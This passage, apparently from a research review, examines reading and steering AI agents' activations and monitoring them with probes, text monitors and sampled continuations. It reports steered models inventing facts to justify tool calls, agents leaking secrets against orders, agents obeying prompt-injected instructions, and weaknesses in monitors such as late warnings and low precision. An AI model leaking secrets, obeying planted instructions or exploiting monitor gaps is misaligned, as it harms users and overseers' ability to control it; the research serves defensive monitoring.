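| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Forced move switched to the one named |
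|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from what the sentence naming a move claimed. But that sentence came immediately before the model had to answer, so the model may have copied the move without reconsidering the route. It had no chance to check the map again and reject the move.

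### Changing the agent's activations

The activation experiments edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, just before the phrase that forces a move. A small network could predict from these activations how settled the choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline given the length of the trace.

Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the agent choose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same length. Swapping in a few dimensions from a prefix where the model preferred a different move never produced that different move. Replacing the activations of the whole window at one layer produced it in 20.8% of cases and changed the forced move to some other move in another 4.2%.

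About five in six of the changes caused by the full replacement were to the move preferred at the other prefix. If the replacement had merely disrupted the model, the changes would probably have been spread over the other three moves, so the window does seem to carry some information about which move to make. The 20.8% effect is also more substantial than it looks, because the model could still read the unedited activations of all the earlier reasoning, often more than a thousand tokens.

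The failure of the steering direction is harder to interpret. The network decoded how settled the agent was, whereas the steering was meant to change which move the agent preferred. Decoding how settled it was, even accurately, gives little reason to expect that steering would change its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues also had no direction known to steer this model's moves, so they could not check that their method could work. They say the result does not show that the information is unused.

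### Steering the decision to call a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* had more success with steering. It studied whether reasoning models call a tool at all, testing Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the benchmarks BFCL and When2Call. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools cannot help.

A linear probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in all four. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. Predictions before the reasoning agreed with those at its end more than 80% of the time.

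The paper takes this as evidence that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. But the prompt may explain part of the result, because many requests in these benchmarks either match an available tool or clearly do not. The paper reports no text-only baseline to test this.

To test for a causal role, the researchers steered with a difference of average activations, as Wu and colleagues did to switch tools. They took the average over examples that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average over examples that did not, both measured before any reasoning. Adding a positive multiple $\alpha$ of this difference pushes the model toward a call, and adding a negative one pushes it away. They added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, and let the model finish its reasoning and act. The table gives the share of 100 test examples in which the decision changed at the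 strongest setting of $\alpha$ (30 for GLM on BFCL and 12 everywhere else).

| Model and benchmark | Pushed toward a call | Pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. But the pushes were very strong, since at $\alpha=1$ the push already equals the average difference between the two kinds of example. Even at $\alpha=4$, Qwen3-4B changed only 6% to 16% of its decisions. The experiment shows that the direction can control the decision when the push is strong enough, but not that it normally does.

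### Reasoning that fits the changed decision

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play music. With steering, it still identifies the mismatch between the request and the tool, but concludes that the user must want to set the volume and sets it to 100.

Two language models compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the cases where steering had produced a call. In 108 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In 48, it had acknowledged a problem, such as a missing detail, and dismissed it. Of the 88 agreed cases where steering had prevented a call, only four relied on invention, while 61 showed much longer deliberation or visible wavering. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton,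 for instance, the steered model deliberated over whether the city's name needed a state, and eventually asked the user for more details.

The difference may arise because a model that calls an unsuitable tool has to make up a use for it, while a model that declines can always find something to be unsure about. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to see an excuse.

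The paper describes the changed reasoning as rationalization, a justification of a decision already made. But the push acted on every token of the reasoning, so it may instead have changed the text, which then led to a different action. This would also explain why steering Qwen3-4B usually worked better when the model reasoned. On When2Call, the strongest push toward a call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without.

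Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, faced the same ambiguity with yes-or-no questions. In five models without special training for long reasoning, probes predicted the answer before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering at right angles to it. Some steered models invented a false premise, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others wrote correct premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

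When a steered model's conclusion contradicts its own premises, this suggests that steering can bypass the written argument. But steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it may have just made one answer token more likely. Cox and colleagues suggest turning steering off just before the answer to distinguish these explanations. They also tested a reasoning model, where probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

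### Why the experiments disagree

The main results differ in what the researchers changed and in how soon afterwards they measured the outcome.

| Experiment | What changed | What they measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues, text | One sentence at the end of the prefix | Move forced at once | 62.5% to 100% switched |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail scenario | One off-policy sentence within the reasoning | Email after full continuation | Little change |
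| Okcu and colleagues, steering | The last 12 or fewer reasoning tokens | Move forced at once | 3.6%, same as random |
| *Therefore I am. I Think* | Every token, with a strong push | Decision after full reasoning | 11% to 79% switched |
| Wu and colleagues | The last token before the tool's name | Tool named next | 56% to 78% switched |

The sentence experiments probably got different results mostly because they left the models different amounts of time to recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and then sampled eight full continuations from each altered trace. The models usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the model was small or the change came early. Irrelevant or misleading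 insertions could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that inserting a wrong answer changed most forced answers but few eventual ones at the same prefixes. Okcu and colleagues measured only forced moves. Their agent might have returned to its original move if they had let it continue.

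Recovery cannot explain why steering failed in the grid, because the agent had to move immediately there too. A more likely reason is the location of the edit. Wu and colleagues changed the token from which the model was about to produce the tool's name. In the grid, the edited tokens came before the forcing phrase, and the model could still draw on everything earlier.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* shows that the effect of changing activations depends on where the change is made. It used pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as asking the model to "write" or "discuss" a function, and kept pairs where the verb determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. The researchers copied activations from one prompt to the other, one position at a time. To change the decision, they had to copy activations at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later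 layers. Adding or subtracting the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token, at layer 24 and normal strength, switched the decision in every test pair.

The same vector was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random vectors changed the outcome in at most 1.5% of cases. The model ran without reasoning and the test covered only its first token, so these figures don't show whether the effect of one edit would last through a thousand tokens of reasoning.

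The models differ too. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. *Therefore I am. I Think* left it out of the steering experiments on the grounds that such models need a different steering technique. The failure in the grid may therefore be due as much to the method as to the agent. The tasks also differ, since choosing a move depends on working out a route, while a model may lean toward or away from calling a tool as soon as it reads the prompt.

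Models also sometimes resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B openly corrected itself, restarted and gave a better answer while the steering was still active. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. The count includes only openly stated corrections, so when steering has a weak effect after a long continuation, the model may have corrected itself without saying so.

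### What this means for trusting a readout

The sentence experiments show that a few words can change a forced answer without changing the outcome. Suppose the failing-test agent opens a file containing the comment "this test is out of date", and its forced action immediately switches to editing the test. A supervisor should force another action a few sentences later or sample some continuations before treating the switch as a change of plan.

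Even when the forced probability was 0.95 or more, one sentence redirected most of the grid agent's moves. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found much greater stability in the same model on competition mathematics, but it corrupted numbers instead of suggesting another answer. The forced answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when 20% of the numbers after the commitment point were altered, and in 61% when 20% of those before it were altered. An answer that survives damaged working can therefore still change in response to a direct suggestion. The gap between these figures somewhat exaggerates the importance of the earlier text, because the researchers deleted the text after the commitment point when they corrupted the text before it, but left the earlier text intact when they corrupted the later text.

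Failed steering is no reason to discard a probe, because a signal can predict a choice without causing it. Liu used a probe on the same model's activations to flag answers likely to be wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, which is modest but better than five other measures that needed only one pass through the model. But a signal that only accompanies a choice may stop accompanying it when the prompts, the tools or the model's training change, so such a probe needs to be tested again after each change.

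Successful steering is some reassurance on this point, because it shows that the direction can affect the choice. It does not show that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, or that the probe will detect choices the model makes in other ways. An agent might also edit the test because of something it worked out partway through its reasoning, and a probe applied only to the prompt would then have nothing to detect.

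## Monitoring agents with these measurements

A monitor raises an alarm when a reading is above a threshold. The alarm may block a command, pause the agent or call a person. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so a readout can rank actions almost perfectly and still make a poor monitor.

### Predicting a file overwrite

Sarfati's study, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in September 2026, is the closest to the failing-test example. In it, GLM-5.3-Flash worked on real issues from open-source projects, with up to 40 tool calls per task. Its instructions were either to fix the issue or only to write a diagnosis in a new file, without changing any existing files.

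In the main experiment, the agent could act only through bash, a program that runs shell commands. Across 200 fixing tasks and 100 diagnosis tasks, it made 7,914 bash calls, and 546 of them changed or deleted an existing file, according to the file comparison described earlier.

About 91% of the overwrites were Python commands, but only 12.8% of all Python commands overwrote anything. A probe could therefore score fairly well just by recognising Python. To prevent this, Sarfati paired 544 overwrites with harmless commands of the same type, taken from other tasks at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. The probe read the activations at the marker that opens a tool call, before the model had written the tool's name or any of the command. The training data came from eight code repositories and the test data from four others.

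On 350 test calls, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986 and ranked the overwrite above its harmless partner in 97.7% of pairs. A probe trained only to recognise Python commands reached 0.655 on the same calls. A predictor that used the step number, the prompt length and whether there was any reasoning reached 0.576.

The probe still scored 0.978 on the 194 test calls where the agent had left its reasoning empty, just over half of the total. On the 156 calls with some reasoning, the probe scored 0.994, while a language model that judged the reasoning and a trained word-count classifier each scored 0.893. The gap was much wider at a realistic threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, the probe caught 96.9% of these overwrites, the word-count classifier caught 14.1%, and the judge caught 9.4%.

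The judge, however, read only a short description of the setting and the reasoning for the current step. It did not see the earlier commands or their output, which can affect the activations. In the episode where the agent ran its script from the wrong directory, its next reasoning mentioned only the directory and the need to rerun. The judge put the chance of an overwrite at 20%, while the probe's score was far above the threshold. The previous command would have shown a text monitor that the script edits files. The comparison therefore shows that the activations contain more information than the current reasoning, but they may not contain more than the whole conversation.

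### What the probe was detecting

In an earlier version of the experiment, a probe could score well just by detecting which tool the agent would use next. The agent had a separate tool for editing files and used it for 561 of 579 overwrites. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.981, but knowing only the next tool gave 0.959. Sarfati therefore removed the editing tool and collected new data. The old probe still scored 0.940 on the new matched calls, so it had also learned something about overwriting.

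At the threshold Sarfati chose, the new probe caught 166 of 177 test overwrites (93.8%) and flagged 5 of 175 matched harmless commands (2.9%). Its errors suggest that it tracks the agent's intention more than the command's effect. For example, it missed a test run that included a "git stash" command, which sets aside the current changes to files. The agent was presumably trying to run the tests.

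The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files that the agent had created. These edits are labeled harmless because the files did not exist at the start. An operator would have to decide whether such edits should raise an alarm, and the decision would change the false-alarm rate.

More importantly, none of the overwrites broke an instruction. The agent changed no existing file in 2,110 calls on diagnosis tasks, or in 2,864 such calls in the earlier version. Sarfati could therefore test the probe only on overwrites the agent was allowed to make. An agent that breaks a rule may produce different activations, particularly if it has reasons to hide its actions.

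### How many alarms are real

An operator who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be correct. If a share $p$ of calls are overwrites, and the probe flags a share $r$ of overwrites and a share $f$ of harmless calls, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

In Sarfati's data, 546 of 7,914 calls (6.9%) were overwrites. With a recall of $r=0.938$ and a false-positive rate of $f=0.029$, the probe would flag about 512 overwrites and 214 harmless calls, a precision of about 71%. If only one call in a thousand were an overwrite, the probe would catch about 94 of the 100 overwrites in 100,000 calls and raise about 2,900 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

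The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain because it comes from five errors. Its 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 6.5%, which gives the following precisions:

| Share of calls that are overwrites | 1.2% false alarms | 2.9% false alarms | 6.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| 1% | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

The matched commands were chosen to resemble overwrites, so ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms. The probe flagged 10 of 600 read-only calls from the diagnosis tasks, or 1.7%. If one call in a thousand were an overwrite, that false-alarm rate would raise precision only to about 5%. For half the alarms to be correct with overwrites this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. An operator would need to see about 3,200 harmless calls in a row without a false alarm to be reasonably sure the rate was that low.

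False alarms also add up over a task. The diagnosis tasks averaged 21 calls. If each call had an independent 1.7% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of these tasks would be interrupted at least once.

Other probes with high AUROCs miss many positive cases when the threshold must keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents, a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, and 18.9% at 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks, with detection rates of 64.2% and 71.9% when 5% false alarms were allowed. Another benchmark in that paper had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting a threshold, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of even 10%.

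### Acts that break a rule

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on forbidden acts. One agent can read a secret, such as a software deployment token, and has orders never to share it. A second agent asks for the secret as a colleague might, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. Before the first agent writes each reply or tool call, the probe reads that agent's activations at the last token of the prompt. The main model, Qwen3-32B, ran with its reasoning switched off.

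On new episodes, the probe distinguished leaking calls from others in the same scenario and round with an AUROC of 0.98. Raghav had set its threshold to flag 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. At that threshold, it caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never leaked the secret. Leaks made up about 2% of the calls, so only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks.

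A text monitor with no training on these cases caught 10 of the 38 leaks at a similar flag rate. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples as the probe did far better, with an AUROC of 0.96. So most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor came from the labelled examples, which a monitor without access to activations could also use.

The warning also came late. On the development data, the AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak the secret, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the agent would ever leak it, which is hardly better than guessing.

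If every alarm stopped the agent, false alarms would interrupt 59% of the episodes in which it never gave in. These episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only about one in twenty of them caught just 26% of the leaking episodes.

Raghav then changed the rule so that the agent was allowed to share the secret. When the agent disclosed the secret right after reading it, the probe fired 97% to 100% of the time, with or without permission. The probe seems to detect an upcoming disclosure more than an upcoming rule violation. An overwrite probe might behave the same way, in which case an operator would have to check each alarm against the agent's instructions.

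A similar pattern appears in *The Agent Knew* (2026), which forecasts unauthorised actions. Just after the agent had read the decisive fact, a forecast from its activations had an AUROC of only 0.580. This rose to 0.941 at the point of decision, but monitors that read the text did about as well. When the researchers told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the forecast from activations had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.65 for the text monitor.

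### Following a probe through the reasoning

Researchers tried to predict bad answers partway through a model's reasoning before they studied agents. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models. They forced a response after each sentence of the reasoning and labelled that response safe or unsafe. A linear probe predicted the label from the activations at the end of a sentence.

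For a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of requests, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the trace. The human readers also did worse than the probe in a smaller test, and one said studying the 100 training examples properly would have taken 20 hours. When the probe predicted the response that would follow the full trace, its F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. Chan and colleagues concluded that the probe needed about half the trace to be reliable.

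Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, extended the idea from readings at single points to a curve over the whole trace. They call this curve a probe trajectory, and compute it in four steps:

1. At each token $i$, a small network turns the activations into a vector $z_i$.
2. For each component of the vector, the method keeps the highest value so far, $\tilde z_t=\max_{1\le i\le t}z_i$.
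3. A classifier turns $\tilde z_t$ into a probability, for example that the final response will be harmful.
4. A second classifier takes features of the whole curve, such as its average, its slope, how much it fluctuates and where it ends, and makes the final prediction.

Step 2 matters because readings at single tokens are unstable. Without it, the probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Across seven reasoning models and four kinds of training data, probes that read only the last token predicted harmful responses with an average AUROC of 0.720. Keeping the highest values raised this to 0.925, and simple averaging raised it to 0.913. The probes for overwrites and leaks can work with one token because they always read it at the same point, just before the model acts.

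The shape of the curve helped most when the probe was weak. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where a single reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the features of the curve added 21.7 points on average. Some of those single readings were worse than guessing, so a method could improve on them just by detecting that the score was reversed. For one Gemma model on unfamiliar data, the single reading scored 0.307, so reversing it would give 0.693. A classifier that used the curve reached 0.802 without training on that data and 0.933 after training on it.

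Predictions of harmful responses improved gradually over the trace, but predictions of mathematical errors were almost as good after 5% of the trace as at the end. This may be because a probe can detect that a problem is hard well before the model has made any particular mistake. For five of the seven models, a classifier of curves trained on one of two mathematics datasets did not improve predictions on the other.

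These experiments predicted whether a final response would be harmful or wrong, and did not involve agents using tools. A trajectory also tracks only the label its probe was trained to predict, so it would not show which harmful action an agent was about to take.

### How much can be known before the action

A monitor may fail to predict an action because it misreads the evidence, or because the agent's action is not yet determined. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, a study of prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a bill. The researchers replayed each run up to the point where the agent read the planted instruction, then sampled several continuations in a simulated environment.

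Let $p(s)$ be the share of continuations from situation $s$ that obey the attacker, and $\bar y$ the share over all situations. The part of the outcome that is fixed once the agent has read the instruction is

$$V=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

$V$ is 1 if the agent always obeys in some situations and never in others, and 0 if the chance of obeying is the same in all of them. For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so reasoning moved part of the decision later. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation in outcomes was fixed when the model read the instruction, 78% after 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70%.

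This sets a limit on any early monitor, which Jia and colleagues estimated by ranking runs according to how often new continuations from the same prefix obeyed the attacker. They compared only runs that started from the same situation, because a monitor can otherwise score well just by recognising dangerous situations. After 30% of the reasoning on the banking tasks, the best possible AUROC was about 0.78. Two weaker text monitors scored at chance (0.50 and 0.53), although they had been told the planted instruction. Three stronger monitors came much closer to the limit and were significantly below it in only 3 of 18 comparisons across the tasks and models.

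Another monitor sampled four continuations from the current prefix and had GPT-5 judge their tool calls. This monitor stayed within 0.04 of the limit, even though GPT-5 did not know which instruction the attacker had planted. In one run, the planted instruction asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the instruction, and all the text monitors gave it a score near zero. The agent went on to change the password, as it did in all four sampled continuations, and only the monitor that sampled them caught it.

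When GPT-4o replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the scores fell 0.17 to 0.38 below the limit because GPT-4o often failed to distinguish the attacker's actions from the user's. In the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did no better than trained text classifiers.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) found that a probe can appear to predict whether a model will obey an attack when it is mostly detecting the attack's presence. A probe trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary runs gave early warning of all 141 runs in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went on to make an unsafe call, but it also flagged all 99 attacked runs in which the model did not. A probe trained only on attacked runs predicted unsafe calls up to two steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.853, about the same as a trained text classifier (0.855).

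Sinha also tested free-text descriptions of activations as a monitor. A word-based classifier trained on the descriptions reached only 0.570, or 0.704 with three descriptions of each activation. As in other tests, the descriptions included made-up details, such as a savings balance in a task about a yoga class. A better way of reading the descriptions might recover more, but in these tests converting the activations to text lost most of the information about the coming action.

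### Whether the agent has settled

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to detect agents that settle on an approach too early. They ran the same question several times and compared the activations at the end of the same step. For $n$ runs with activations $h_1,\ldots,h_n$, their measure is the average similarity over all pairs,

$$\text{Sim}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

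A high value means that the runs have reached similar internal states. This differs from the commitment point, which belongs to a single trace.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered each of 100 questions ten times, using a document search tool. When the runs' activations were more similar at step 4, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The similarity of the documents they had found had a stronger correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text the runs had retrieved, the activations added no significant predictive power. On the harder half of the questions, there was no correlation with activation similarity even without this control.

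A monitor based on three partial runs predicted whether a question's runs would vary a lot or a little with an AUROC of 0.81. With ten runs, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for distinguishing the most variable fifth of questions from the least variable fifth. It was 0.73 when the same features were used with ten runs to divide all the questions into a more variable half and a less variable half.

These measurements do not show whether the agent is right. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Like entropy, similarity does not identify what the agent has settled on. Mehta and Datta suggest using it to decide where more samples or a human review would help, and checking correctness separately.

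### Cost, access and warning time

The readouts differ in what an operator must have access to, how much computation they add, and how early they are informative.

| Readout | Access needed | Extra computation per check | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Reasoning text | One call to another model | Once the text reveals the plan |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Almost none | Best just before the action |
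| Forced tool call | Ability to continue from a prefix | One short branch | Early for tool names, late for most arguments |
| Sampled continuations and a judge | Ability to continue from a prefix, usually a copy of the environment | Several continuations and judge calls | From early in the reasoning, if the agent waits |
| Free-text description | Activations and a trained describing model | One generated description | Little before the action in Sinha's test |
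| Similarity across runs | Activations from several runs | At least two more partial runs | After about four steps |
| Check of the written command | The command | One check | None, but it can still block the command |

A probe like Sarfati's computes one weighted sum, while the model uses 18 billion parameters for every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were as accurate as a language-model classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error estimates were imprecise. These probes classified users' requests, not agents' actions, and those trained on short prompts often failed on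 long ones.

Adding a second monitor to the probe does not always help. Raghav tried halting the agent only when both the probe and a text monitor raised an alarm, while interrupting at most one in twenty harmless episodes. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, and the probe alone caught 10. In the system Kramár and colleagues tested, the language model handles only the cases where the probe is uncertain, so it can't cancel the probe's confident alarms. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as one who can see the drafted reply.

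Sampling continuations takes far more compute. The median trace on Jia's banking tasks had 1,432 tokens of reasoning, so four continuations from 30% of the way through would add about 4,000 tokens, plus the judge's compute. If the agent keeps running at the same speed, it will reach its action at about the same time as its copies, so the continuations give no early warning unless the operator pauses the agent.

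The warning from Sarfati's overwrite probe was much shorter. When Sarfati moved a similar probe earlier in the reasoning, its AUROC fell from 0.962 one token before its usual position to 0.919 at four and 0.771 at sixteen. That warning is long enough for software to hold the command, but a person would have time to intervene only if the software held it. Text monitors can warn earlier on some tasks. The stronger ones in Jia's study reached 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens on workplace-chat tasks, but needed 1,024 tokens to reach 0.81 to 0.82 on banking tasks.

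Safety also depends on how the readings are used after a probe flags a problem. *PaaT* (Probe as a Tool) lets an agent request readings from probes on its own activations. On a benchmark of harmful tasks, agents complied less often when they could request the readings. Compliance sometimes rose when the surrounding software inserted the same readings into the agent's context without a request.

### Actions that nobody listed

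A probe can detect only the categories in its training data, but those categories can be broad. The overwrites in Sarfati's training data mostly used Python commands, yet the probe also caught all 23 test overwrites that used other commands. If the failing-test agent pinned an older library by editing the project's list of requirements, the probe would probably flag it, even though nobody had listed that action. If the agent installed the older library outside the project, no existing project file would change, so there would be no overwrite for the probe to detect.

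Sampled continuations can reveal any action the agent takes, including the password change that the text monitors missed. But they can miss rare actions, and the judge has to recognise a sampled action as a problem. Jia's judge was not given the planted instruction, but its prompt did ask whether the agent was following one. A forced tool call can also contain an unexpected path or command, but it shows only one possibility. A text monitor can detect a plan that nobody listed in advance if the agent writes it down. Free-text descriptions could in principle reveal a plan the agent has not written down, but so far they are too vague and too often wrong about details to be relied on.

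For file changes, Sarfati recommends combining the probe with a snapshot of the files or a write-protected copy of the project. A snapshot records every changed file, including those changed by a script the agent ran for another purpose, but only after the change. Write protection blocks such changes however the agent attempts them, provided the operator can specify in advance which files must not change.
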